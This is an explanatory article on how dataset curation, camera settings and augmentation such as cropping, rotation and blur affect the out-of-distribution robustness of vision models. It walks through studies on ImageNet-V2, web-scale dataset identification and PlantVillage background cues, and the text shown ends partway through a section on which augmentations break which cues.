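# Dataset bias and image augmentation: how cropping, rotation, brightness, blur, noise and resizing affect the real-world robustness of vision models

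## What dataset bias, augmentation and real-world robustness mean

A vision model is a program that takes in a picture and returns an answer about it, such as what object it shows or where a pedestrian is. Developers train the model by collecting example pictures, labeling each with the right answer, and adjusting the model until its answers fit the examples. Because people choose which pictures to collect, the collection differs systematically from the part of the world it is meant to represent. This difference is called dataset bias. Real-world robustness means that the trained model keeps answering correctly on pictures from cameras, places and collections that its developers didn't draw on. Augmentation means randomly altering the training pictures, for example by cropping, rotating, brightening or blurring them, usually without changing the labels. It takes little effort, and makers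 of augmentation software recommend it for getting a robust model from a limited dataset.

### From the shelf to the model

SKU-110K, a public dataset of supermarket shelves, makes the steps easy to follow because *Precise Detection in Densely Packed Scenes* (2019) describes most of them. The scene is a tightly packed shelf. To capture it, dozens of paid workers used their own phones to photograph shelves in thousands of stores, including in the United States, Europe and East Asia. Nobody regulated the phone, angle or light, so these and other capture conditions, such as exposure, focus and distance, vary a good deal from picture to picture.

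Curation means the choices that decide which images enter a dataset, including searches, filters and human approval. Here, the team chose supermarkets because their shelves are unusually crowded, the workers chose where to point their phones, and the team then checked every image and its labels to remove obvious errors. The team then shrank the images from at least five megapixels to about one, discarding at least four-fifths of the pixels before training.

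The remaining steps are much the same everywhere. Training software resizes each image to the fixed shape the model accepts, often a square, randomly alters it, and passes it to the model with its label. After training, the model is used on images that no worker framed and no team reviewed.

The training distribution is the mix of images, including their frequencies, that a model learns from after selection, resizing and augmentation. The deployment distribution is the mix it receives in actual use. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the images in a test or in actual use. A natural shift comes from a change in the world, such as a new camera or a new country. Synthetic corruptions are degradations, such as computed noise or blur, that researchers add to existing images to make artificial test images.

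### How a model learns from labelled examples

To a computer an image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns that grid into one score for every category on a fixed list and answers with the category that scores highest. During training, the software compares the scores with the label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the answer is bad. It then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next images. Over the whole run this pushes down the average

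(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

where xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's answer and l the loss.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that developers want a low average loss over all the images a model could receive, and that the n images in the dataset only stand in for those. A kind of view that makes up one per cent of the dataset carries about one per cent of the weight in the dataset's average, and a missing kind carries none. The chapter mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame. The training set had contained no such pictures.

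An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a category and a bounding box. *Object Detection and Bounding Boxes* describes this rectangle by the coordinates of its upper-left and lower-right corners. The loss adds a penalty for the wrong category to a penalty for the distance between the model's box and the box a human annotator drew. Each annotated box is a labelled example, so the 8,233 images in the SKU-110K training set contain 1,210,431 examples, about 147 per image.

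### Images of the same origin and images from elsewhere

Developers test a model on images that they have kept out of training. In SKU-110K, no shelf display from the same shop appears in both the training and the test images, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising the shelf. Even so, the test images come from the same round of collection, by the same kind of worker with the same kind of phone. Accuracy on such held-out images is called in-distribution accuracy. It shows that the model has learned something beyond the individual training pictures, but any bias common to the whole collection is also present in the test images.

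The same textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test scenes from that engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. Testing on more scenes from the engine would have raised confidence in the detector without revealing the problem.

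Accuracy on images of a different origin is out-of-distribution accuracy, and measuring it takes images whose origin somebody has recorded. A group of images with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera, is a domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with such records, most of them images, and compared scores. A model that looked for tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals it had trained on, and on 70.3% from a hospital it had not. For species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras absent from training. (That score averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.)

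A drop like this could also occur because the new images are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat-head detector on a mixture that included images from the test countries, and ran both models on the same test images. The second model scored 63.3 and the original 49.6, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap. However, they chose their datasets because the drops were large. Some other real shifts they examined, including driving scenes from new locations, caused no appreciable drop, so the effect of a new image source needs to be tested.

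Those results are from 2020, but the pattern has lasted. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a mid-2010s network design that researchers still use for comparison, trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, the best-known labelled image collection. The model correctly classified 76.7% of ImageNet's own held-out photographs and 65.2% of those in ImageNet-V2, a later collection made by imitating the original procedure. It scored 24.4% on sketches of the same categories and 25.4% on paintings, toys and other renditions. It scored 2.5% on ImageNet-A, partly because the makers of that collection kept photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had got wrong. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to score higher on other data too, so researchers also measure how far a model's accuracy on other data exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict, which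 they call effective robustness.

Large recent models are also affected by dataset bias. In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, developers now start from foundation models, which are large networks that serve as a common base for many tasks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of ten of them. For all but one, the medical centre a tissue image came from could be identified from the model's internal representation of the image with 93–99% accuracy, and the models' errors traced back to images from the same centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training to counter differences in tissue stain and scanner raised a score of cross-centre robustness for every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366.

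### Changed images and changed frequencies

The changes described so far are in the images themselves. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The standard example, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses, is a model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

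Label shift is a change in how common each category is, while the images within each category look the same as before. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to spot early cancer in camera images of the gullet. The public training set had 158 images with cancerous or precancerous growths and 2,937 without, so about one in twenty showed a growth. The organisers expect about one in a hundred in routine check-ups, so they scored the entries at that ratio. Several of the eleven entries separated the two kinds of image well overall, but for most of them only a small share of the alarms was correct.

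For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal images. Given 100 images of each kind, it raises 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are right. If the number of normal images rises to 10,000 but the detector and the look of the images stay the same, it raises 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so only about 15% are right.

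Data curation can cause this shift unintentionally. According to *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), factories often store only images of faulty parts for training, because storage is limited and a missed defect is expensive. On the production line, most parts are sound, and the model flags too many of them as faulty.

In practice, changes in how images look and in how often each label appears happen together. New wildlife cameras differ in light, angle and vegetation, and also in which animals walk past. The distinction still matters for augmentation, because applying the same augmentation recipe to every training image doesn't change the label proportions. Augmentation also doesn't help when the meaning of a label changes, as the names for soft drinks do between parts of the United States.

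### What augmentation does

Researchers have invented a great many alterations. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, counted 50 techniques in papers from 2020 to 2025, including pictures that generative models produce from scratch. The everyday ones fall into two families. Geometric augmentation moves or rescales the content of the image. Photometric augmentation changes pixel values and leaves everything where it is. Roboflow's *Augmentation Types*, a guide from a company that sells tools for preparing image datasets, lists the real variation that each alteration imitates:

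| Alteration | Family | What it does | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop zoom | geometric | cuts out part of the image and enlarges it to full size | objects nearer, off centre or partly out of frame |
| Flip | geometric | mirrors the image | objects that face the other way |
| Rotation | geometric | turns the image by some angle | a camera that nobody held level |
| Brightness | photometric | makes all pixels lighter or darker | stronger or weaker lighting |
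| Blur | photometric | mixes each pixel with its neighbours | a lens out of focus |
| Noise | photometric | overwrites scattered pixels with wrong values | dead pixels and speckle |

The software picks a random value within a range that the developer sets, so one image may come out a little darker and the next a little tilted. Some tools store several altered copies of each image before training, and others make a new one each time the image comes up in training. Either way, only training images should be altered. Apart from resizing, test images should stay as the camera took them so that the score measures performance on real pictures.

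Augmentation must preserve the label, meaning that the label must still be right after the image is changed. *What Is Image Augmentation?*, the guide to the widely used Albumentations library, frames this as whether a human annotator would still give the altered image the same label. Roboflow's *Image Augmentation* gives two examples of failure. Mirroring a left-pointing arrow makes it point right while its label still reads "left", and a shift in hue can turn a red traffic light green. In object detection, the bounding boxes are part of the label and must move with the image. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box that spans 100 to 180 horizontally must span 460 to 540 after a left-right flip. If the software doesn't move the box, it raises no error, and the model learns to look in the wrong place. Photometric changes don't require moving the boxes.

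Training minimises the average loss over the training images, so augmentation can improve robustness by adding conditions those images lack. If the training photographs all show well-lit shelves but some shops are dim, adding darkened copies makes mistakes on dim shelves count towards the loss, and the model should then cope with real dim shelves. This works to the extent that the altered images resemble those the model receives in use. According to Albumentations, alterations no camera could produce may also help, as long as the label stays obvious, because they stop the model from relying on a single feature such as colour.

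### A recipe for shop shelves

The following recipe is invented, as an illustration. It is for a model that finds products on shop shelves, and it has the form that common tools use, with a fixed resizing step and then random alterations within set ranges:

- stretch each frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels to 640 by 640
- crop zoom of up to 20%
- rotation of up to 15 degrees either way
- brightness up or down by as much as 25%
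- blur of up to 2.5 pixels
- noise on up to 5% of pixels

Every line of the recipe except the stretch corresponds to an obvious condition in real shops. Cameras hang at different distances and aren't always level, some aisles are darker than others, and cheap lenses go out of focus. A developer could easily conclude that the recipe covers the conditions in a new shop.

Selection and resizing happen before the random changes, which can only alter frames that somebody kept. If the people who chose the frames passed over half-empty shelves, or took every frame in one chain of shops, rotation and blur cannot supply what is missing. Resizing a widescreen frame to a square makes every product narrower relative to its height, and those shapes match the ones in use only if the software in the shop resizes its frames in the same way.

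The ranges are also questionable. Albumentations advises developers who want to imitate real conditions to start from measured variation, so if cameras in use tilt by up to 7 degrees, rotation should start near 7. The recipe records no such measurement. If the cameras in the new shop are bolted to the ceiling, they may never tilt by 15 degrees, and they look down on the shelves from higher than a phone held at eye level.

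## How selecting images changes what a model sees

If two datasets were both fair samples of what people see, nobody could tell from a single photograph which one it came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this idea in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. For their "Name That Dataset" test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets that researchers used at the time. The classifier named the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still improving as they added training images.

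Some of this is unsurprising, since some collections held street scenes and others held single objects. A repeat of the test used only cars, cut out of the pictures in five datasets. The classifier was 61% accurate, against 20% for guessing. The cars it most easily matched to their dataset had obvious quirks. Those from Caltech-101 were mostly side views, those from ImageNet included racing cars, and those from LabelMe often had small objects in front of them.

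These differences hurt object recognition as well. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and scored it by average precision, which is out of 100 and rewards ranking images with cars above images without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the other five. The one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC, where cars were photographed from less standard angles, only fell from 35.2 to 32.6. The methods predate modern neural networks, so the scores are out of date.

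"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) suggests four likely causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from preferring some kinds of picture, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from photographers taking similar pictures of the same object. Label bias arises because categories are vague, so one annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the images without the object, from which a model learns what the object is not. When car and person detectors were also tested on images without those objects from other datasets, detection scores fell by about 20% for three popular datasets. A product detector trained only on images of shelves could fail similarly on a shopping trolley.

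### The same test on web-scale datasets

Datasets have since grown from thousands of images to billions, and their makers hoped that size and variety would reduce the bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on three of these larger datasets. YFCC contains Flickr photographs, CC contains captioned pictures from across the internet, and DataComp contains about a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A neural network trained on a million images from each correctly classified 84.7% of new images by source, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

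Liu and He tested whether a network could identify an image's source dataset by memorising its training images. They drew three pretend datasets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise small samples perfectly, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level for three datasets. They also tested whether the network relies on technical traces, such as the way a website compresses its files, by degrading all the training and test images and training again. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong colour changes, 78.1% after heavy blur, 75.1% after strong noise and 68.4% after shrinking every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network must also use what the pictures show.

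Random cropping made a network better at identifying which dataset an image came from. With a million images per dataset, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 84.2%. Cropping makes individual images harder to memorise, which pushes the network towards patterns that many images in a dataset share, including the dataset's biases.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute that the accuracy reflects differences in content. They noticed that the three datasets have different mixes of original image sizes. Resizing to the network's fixed input shrinks a large photograph a great deal and may enlarge a thumbnail. Shrinking and enlarging each leave faint, regular traces in the pixels, and they argue that the colour changes, noise and blur in the earlier experiments don't remove these traces. They were also suspicious because a tiny network, with 7,000 adjustable numbers,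 had reached 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, far above the human score.

To test their explanation, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave meaningless generated textures to three networks that had learned the task on real images. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 textures measuring 640 by 640, a size common in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

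In a second experiment, they trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that they shrank and enlarged again. These networks reached 88–89% accuracy, slightly higher than networks trained on the images themselves. The differences still contain the outlines of objects, so the textures are clearer evidence. In a third experiment, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Liu and He's accuracy fell less, to 78.4%, when they reduced images to 64 by 64, but they had trained on a hundred times as many images.

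Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar numerical descriptions to an image and to cropped or recoloured copies of it. They sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of these descriptions, without using the dataset names, then paired the groups with the datasets in whichever way placed the most images correctly, which was 47%. The same method placed 82% correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so it can find categories that differ in content. The correctly placed images had clear themes: people, indoor scenes and clothing for CC, products and logos for DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles for YFCC.

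The textures are strong evidence that networks use traces of image size, but the 47% is weaker evidence that the content hardly differs. Sorting by similarity finds the largest differences between images, and two datasets can contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. Suppose that 60% of the images in one dataset and 40% in another show outdoor scenes. Someone who knew only whether each image was outdoors would name the right dataset just 60% of the time, yet a model trained on the first dataset would get 50% more outdoor scenes than a model trained on the second. That is a real distribution shift, and a developer can correct it only by changing the mix of images. Size traces are easier to correct because they come from a processing step that the developer controls.

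### Photographers and camera settings

Selection starts with the photographer, but the camera usually sets the exposure. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) examined the camera settings stored in the image files of thirteen common datasets. Of the roughly 980 million images that could still be downloaded, some 45 million had all three settings it studied, so the results describe a small part of the data. Among photographs with recorded settings, 72% used fully or partly automatic exposure. Most images are therefore well exposed, and the settings suggest that most were taken in well-lit places.

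The three settings are shutter speed (how long the sensor collects light), aperture (how wide the lens opens, written as an f-number that is smaller for a wider opening) and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal). Photographers measure exposure in stops. One stop more doubles it and one stop less halves it, so a photograph two stops under-exposed got a quarter of the right amount. The usual formula is

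EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

where EV is the exposure value, N the f-number and t the time in seconds. At f/8, 1/125 of a second and ISO 100, EV is about 13. At 1/250 of a second and ISO 200 it is also about 13, because the stronger amplification makes up for the shorter time. The two photographs look almost the same if the lighting is the same.

To test how much exposure settings matter, Kotseruba and Tsotsos built a dataset without using automatic exposure. They put a camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room and arranged 100 scenes on grey cloth, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, ties or laptops. They lit each scene at two levels, roughly matching an overcast day and twilight, and photographed it with every combination of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. After discarding frames that were almost entirely black or white, they had 37,558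 photographs. They measured each photograph's exposure in stops above or below what the camera's automatic mode would have chosen.

They tested 23 image classifiers on these photographs. Two did about as well as on ImageNet, and the others lost 10 to 50 points, although the objects belong to ImageNet's categories and the scenes are simple. Much of the loss came from badly exposed images. The classifiers were most accurate within about two stops of good exposure, where eight of the ten best matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Accuracy fell outside that range, more in dark images than in bright ones. All the classifiers that scored above 80% were large and had trained on at least 400 million images. One of these, trained on two billion web images, still recognised over 70% of objects in nearly black and nearly white photographs.

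Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of the same scene taken at the same exposure but with different camera settings. The photographs in each group look nearly identical to a person, but the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers in nearly 10% of the groups. Sixteen object detectors lost accuracy more steeply than the classifiers as exposure worsened, and the detectors did worse on bright images than on dark ones.

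The age of the photographs in a dataset also affects what a model recognises. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the modern phones they were tested on, and often labelled them as iPods. Most ImageNet photographs are more than a decade old, so its "phone" pictures mainly show flip phones and phones with keyboards, while the devices in its "iPod" pictures often look like modern phones.

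Forty-three people viewed 8,600 of the photographs for a fifth of a second each and either named or counted the objects. Thirteen vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, did the same tasks. Across all exposures, people scored 66% and the best model scored 77%. At the exposure that suited people best, they scored 89% and the best model scored 80%.

People lost most of their accuracy on dark photographs. They could only guess when images were more than three stops under-exposed, because these looked mostly black. They stayed accurate on over-exposed photographs and beat nearly all the models. The over-exposed photographs therefore still showed the objects clearly enough to recognise, so missing information can't explain the models' errors on them.

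Kotseruba and Tsotsos deliberately kept the viewing time short to limit the brain's chance to re-examine an image, which hurt people's performance. The vision-language models were small open ones, so their scores don't indicate how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The photographs also come from a single camera, not from the phones and webcams that many applications use. Automatic exposure in the training images plausibly caused the losses, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't retrain any models on more varied exposures.

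### Uploads, searches and human approval

People upload only some of their photographs, chosen for their own reasons. Participants in Liu and He's human test associated the Flickr images with people, scenery and weddings, and the DataComp images with products on white backgrounds. Searching the uploaded images by the name of an object mostly returns pictures in which that object is the subject and is usually large and near the centre.

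ImageNet's candidate images came from online searches, and paid online workers picked the ones that showed the right category. Only images picked by a convincing majority stayed in the dataset. A photo of a goldfish half hidden in a murky pond could drop out at any stage, because the photographer might not upload it, a search for "goldfish" might not find it, or too few workers might recognise the fish.

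Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much these steps matter by repeating them. They ran similar searches on Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period, and showed workers grids of 48 candidates with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues also mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then chose ten new images per category so that the new test set, ImageNet-V2, had the same spread of selection frequencies as the old one.

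Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points across models from a decade of research. The best went from 82.9% to 72.2%. One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, with models lying close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

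in percentage points. A gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one on the new, and the ranking of models barely changed. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates to find out how much the approval step could matter.

| How they chose ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
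|---|---|---|
| Match the spread in ImageNet | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that most workers picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

In the same survey, an average of 71% of workers accepted each original ImageNet image. All three new sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet model accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. Models tend to classify images correctly when nearly every worker accepts them.

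The first row of the table is still odd, since the new images had matching selection frequencies and should have been about equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would pick an image. The Flickr candidates had not been screened, so most had low true frequencies, and one that eight of ten workers picked quite likely had a lower true frequency than its votes suggested. An ImageNet image with eight votes had already passed one selection, so its true frequency was probably higher.

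Selecting images is like matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Suppose you flip each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that came up heads every time. Their results are the same as those of the rigged coins, and only more flips will reveal the difference.

In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues worked out the mixture exactly. If n workers judge each image, the true selection frequencies in the new dataset follow

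n/(n + c) × (the ImageNet distribution) + c/(n + c) × (the Flickr distribution)

where c depends on how the true frequencies are spread. In their illustration c is 4, so with ten workers about 29% of the weight stays on the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With forty workers it is 9%, and it never reaches zero.

They then collected new judgements from forty workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2 images, so the new images were harder. They estimated that this difference accounted for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average fall in accuracy. The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) may come from other differences between the datasets or from tuning to the old test.

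ResNet-50 probably scores lower on ImageNet-V2 mostly because a noisy approval step let through harder images, and only slightly because the world changed. A modest change in how strictly people approve images for a dataset can shift measured accuracy by more than years of work on models.

### Automatic filters and typical images

A billion pictures are too many for paid workers to check, so the makers of web-scale datasets use models as filters. A common choice is CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. These filters discard many pictures with mismatched captions. They also tend to favour typical images, for much the same reason as the workers did. A horse in profile in an open field matches the word "horse" better than a horse seen from behind through a fence.

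In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic images, meaning pictures from generative models, with real photographs. They counted a photograph as typical if it was the closest match for at least one other photograph in its category, and as varied otherwise. This divided most categories roughly in half. The synthetic images with the highest CLIP scores were closer to the typical half. The difference was small but appeared with all three networks they used to compare images. With one of them, the average similarity was 0.839 to the typical half and 0.805 to the varied half.

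The effect on training was larger. They trained ViT-B/16, a common image network, on the real ImageNet images plus three million synthetic ones, and varied only how they picked the synthetic images:

| Synthetic images added | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 70.9% |
| Random choice | 73.5% |
| Balance of realism and variety | 74.0% |

The last row is their own method, which favours synthetic images that resemble real ones but lie away from the typical examples. Filtering by CLIP score was worse than not filtering. The drop in accuracy was larger when they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it further on a million synthetic images alone. It scored 62.6% with the CLIP selection and 71.9% with a random one.

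Filtering is more useful for web images, whose captions are often wrong, than for generated ones. A generator makes each picture for a given category, so few labels are wrong, and it already produces too many typical images. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among generators. Picking the images closest to real photographs worked best with the weakest generator, but variety mattered more with better generators and more training images.

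Current pipelines combine many filters. *Sapiens2* (Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta reduced about four billion web images to about one billion to train a family of models that analyse pictures of people. The team detected people, estimated head poses, scored images for aesthetic quality and realism, used CLIP, and looked for overlaid text. They kept only images with at least one person measuring 384 pixels or more on the shorter side. Then they removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest by similarity and sampled from the groups to balance poses, viewpoints, clothing, scene types and lighting. Small human audits helped them set the thresholds.

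The balancing step counteracts the pull towards typical images by limiting how many near-identical portraits can enter the dataset. But it can only choose among images that passed the earlier filters. A street camera frame in which every person is 100 pixels tall fails the size rule, even if it could be useful for a model that will run on street cameras.

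## When the way photographs were taken reveals the label

A bias that correlates with the labels is worse than one that affects every image equally. If only the photographs of one category are dark, a model can learn to identify that category by its darkness. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in deployment is called a spurious cue. Differences in how hospitals stain tissue can create spurious cues, and so can the fixed background of each wildlife camera.

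In the PlantVillage dataset, the way the photographs were taken can reveal the label. The dataset contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves on plain backgrounds, in 38 classes. Each class pairs a crop with a disease or with "healthy", such as tomato with leaf mold or healthy grape.

### One disease, one field, one sheet of paper

*An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes a collection of leaf photographs that the team hoped would lead to phone apps for diagnosing crops. Two technicians took most of the pictures at agricultural research stations in the United States. They visited a field trial of a crop with one disease, picked leaves and laid each one outdoors on grey or black paper. They photographed each leaf four to seven times with a compact camera in automatic mode, turning the leaf between shots. The team then cropped away much of the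 paper and rotated the pictures so that every leaf tip pointed up.

Plant pathologists made the diagnoses, and the technicians deliberately tried to photograph in both sun and cloud. But a technician working in a trial of one disease photographs many leaves of the same class in a row, probably on the same paper and in the same weather. Hughes and Salathé don't give the number of sessions per class, but some classes are small enough to photograph in one afternoon. Healthy potato has 152 photographs, which at four to seven per leaf means roughly 20 to 40 leaves.

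Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of each of two diseases. The team took 900 photographs of the first disease and 100 of the second in cloudy weather, and the rest in sunshine. A model that answers "first disease" for every cloudy picture and "second disease" for every sunny one is right 1,800 times out of 2,000, or 90%. It would also score about 90% on held-out pictures from the same sessions. On farms where the weather has nothing to do with the disease, it would be right half the time. Training does not correct this, because the loss is the same whether a correct answer came from the clouds or from the spots on the leaf.

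### 99% on the collection and 31% elsewhere

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) ran the first large test of neural networks on PlantVillage in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. They trained two network designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, in 60 configurations, and the best classified 99.35% of held-out images correctly. A network trained on only a fifth of the collection reached 98.21% on the rest. For about three-quarters of the images, they had records of which ones showed the same leaf, and they kept those images together in either the training or the test set.

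Mohanty and colleagues worried that the networks might be learning the lighting and the equipment, so they made two more versions of the dataset, one in greyscale and one in which a script cut out each leaf and removed the background. The script also corrected colour casts (overall tints), which had been very strong in some parts of the collection. They compared the versions by F1, a score that is high only when a model finds most images of a class and puts few others in it. GoogLeNet, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 99.3 out of 100 on the colour images, 98.0 in greyscale and 99.3 on the cut-out leaves.

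The result shows that a cut-out leaf contains enough information to identify the class, but not that the networks had been relying on the leaves all along. Some of that information could come from the photo session, because the same sunlight lit the leaf and the paper.

Mohanty and colleagues then collected two small sets of images from online sources such as agricultural advice services, and checked them by eye. Accuracy was 31.40% on the first set, of 121 images, and 31.69% on the second, of 119. Guessing would give 2.6%, so the networks had learned something useful. When they limited the first test to nine crops and told the model which crop it was looking at, accuracy rose to 47.8%, against 22.5% for guessing. With so few images, chance could move the scores by about eight points either way, but that is much less than the fall of 68 points. The best model on the first set had trained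 on cut-out leaves and the best on the second had trained on ordinary colour images, so removing the background and correcting the tint did not prevent the fall.

They thought that more varied data alone would raise accuracy substantially. But models may be learning the wrong thing from the dataset, in which case more pictures taken with the same protocol wouldn't help.

### Eight pixels of background

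Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested whether the background alone can reveal the label. He kept only eight pixels from each picture, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, where there is normally only paper. He then trained a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees that vote on the answer, to predict the class from those pixels, and it was right on 49.0% of held-out images. As a check, he did the same with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, and got 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

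The eight pixels show only paper, which disease does not affect, so their colour must differ between classes because of how the photographs were taken. Noyan split the images at random, so photographs of the same leaf could end up in both the training and test sets. This may have raised the score, because the random forest could match a sheet of paper to the same sheet in the same light.

Noyan also tried to predict the class from a single number, the amount of blur in the picture. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole images, 10.8% for the background alone and 10.0% for the leaf alone. He concluded that removing the background does not remove the cue, because focus affects the leaf as well as the background.

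The reasoning is sound, but the blur scores are weaker evidence than they look. Guessing gives 2.6% only if the 38 classes are equally common, and they aren't. The largest class, oranges with citrus greening, has 5,507 photographs, so a program that always gave that answer would score about 10%. A random forest that found no pattern would tend to guess each class about as often as it occurs and score around 5%. Blur therefore seems to carry a little information about the class. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a spotted leaf has more fine detail than a smooth one. The 49.0% score from the eight pixels is far above all these baselines.

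### Does a network use the background?

Noyan showed that the background contains information about the label, but a network trained on whole pictures might still ignore it. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four network designs on whole pictures from eight plant datasets, with random rotation, flips and brightness changes. They then tested the networks on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of each test image, enlarged to full size.

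On a version of PlantVillage with 15 classes, the networks averaged 87.5% on whole pictures and 12.9% on patches, against 6.7% for guessing. Unequal class sizes affect this comparison, because always choosing the largest class would score about 15.5% in the usual 15-class version. Dalal and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset of Australian weeds, where patches scored 51.7% against 11.1% for guessing. When they gave every class the same number of test images, the score fell to about chance. They made this correction only for the four datasets with the largest effects, which did not include PlantVillage. A low patch score also doesn't rule out that a network uses clues from how the photographs were taken, since an enlarged patch of paper looks unlike anything it saw in training.

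Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tried to train the dependence away. They used 20,638 PlantVillage images of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. First they trained a compact pretrained network with a standard augmentation recipe:

- rotation of up to 25 degrees either way
- shifts of up to 10% of the width and height
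- zoom of up to 20%
- left-right flips
- brightness between 80% and 120% of the original

This network scored 99.13%. They then trained it further on a mixture of one-third original pictures, one-third leaves on black and one-third leaves on blurred random noise. The final network scored as follows on 3,109 test images:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
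| Background only | 23.58% |

Molhi and colleagues subtract the last score from the first and divide by the first, which gives 0.762. They conclude that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. The scores can't be split that way because leaf and background can carry the same information, and here the two separate scores add up to 120%.

The experiment also does not show whether altering the backgrounds helped. Molhi and colleagues give no background-only score from before the second stage of training, so there is nothing to compare the 23.58% with. Part of that score comes from the masks, which cut out the leaf by colour and leave a leaf-shaped hole whose outline can still reveal the crop. A network that relied partly on the light falling on the leaf would also get a high leaf-only score. Field photographs would have been a better test, but the experiment included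 none.

### Which augmentation could break which cue

Rotation and flips barely change these cues, because a grey sheet of paper stays the same grey. Zooming and shifting can push some of the paper out of the frame, but the leaf stays in view along with its lighting and focus.

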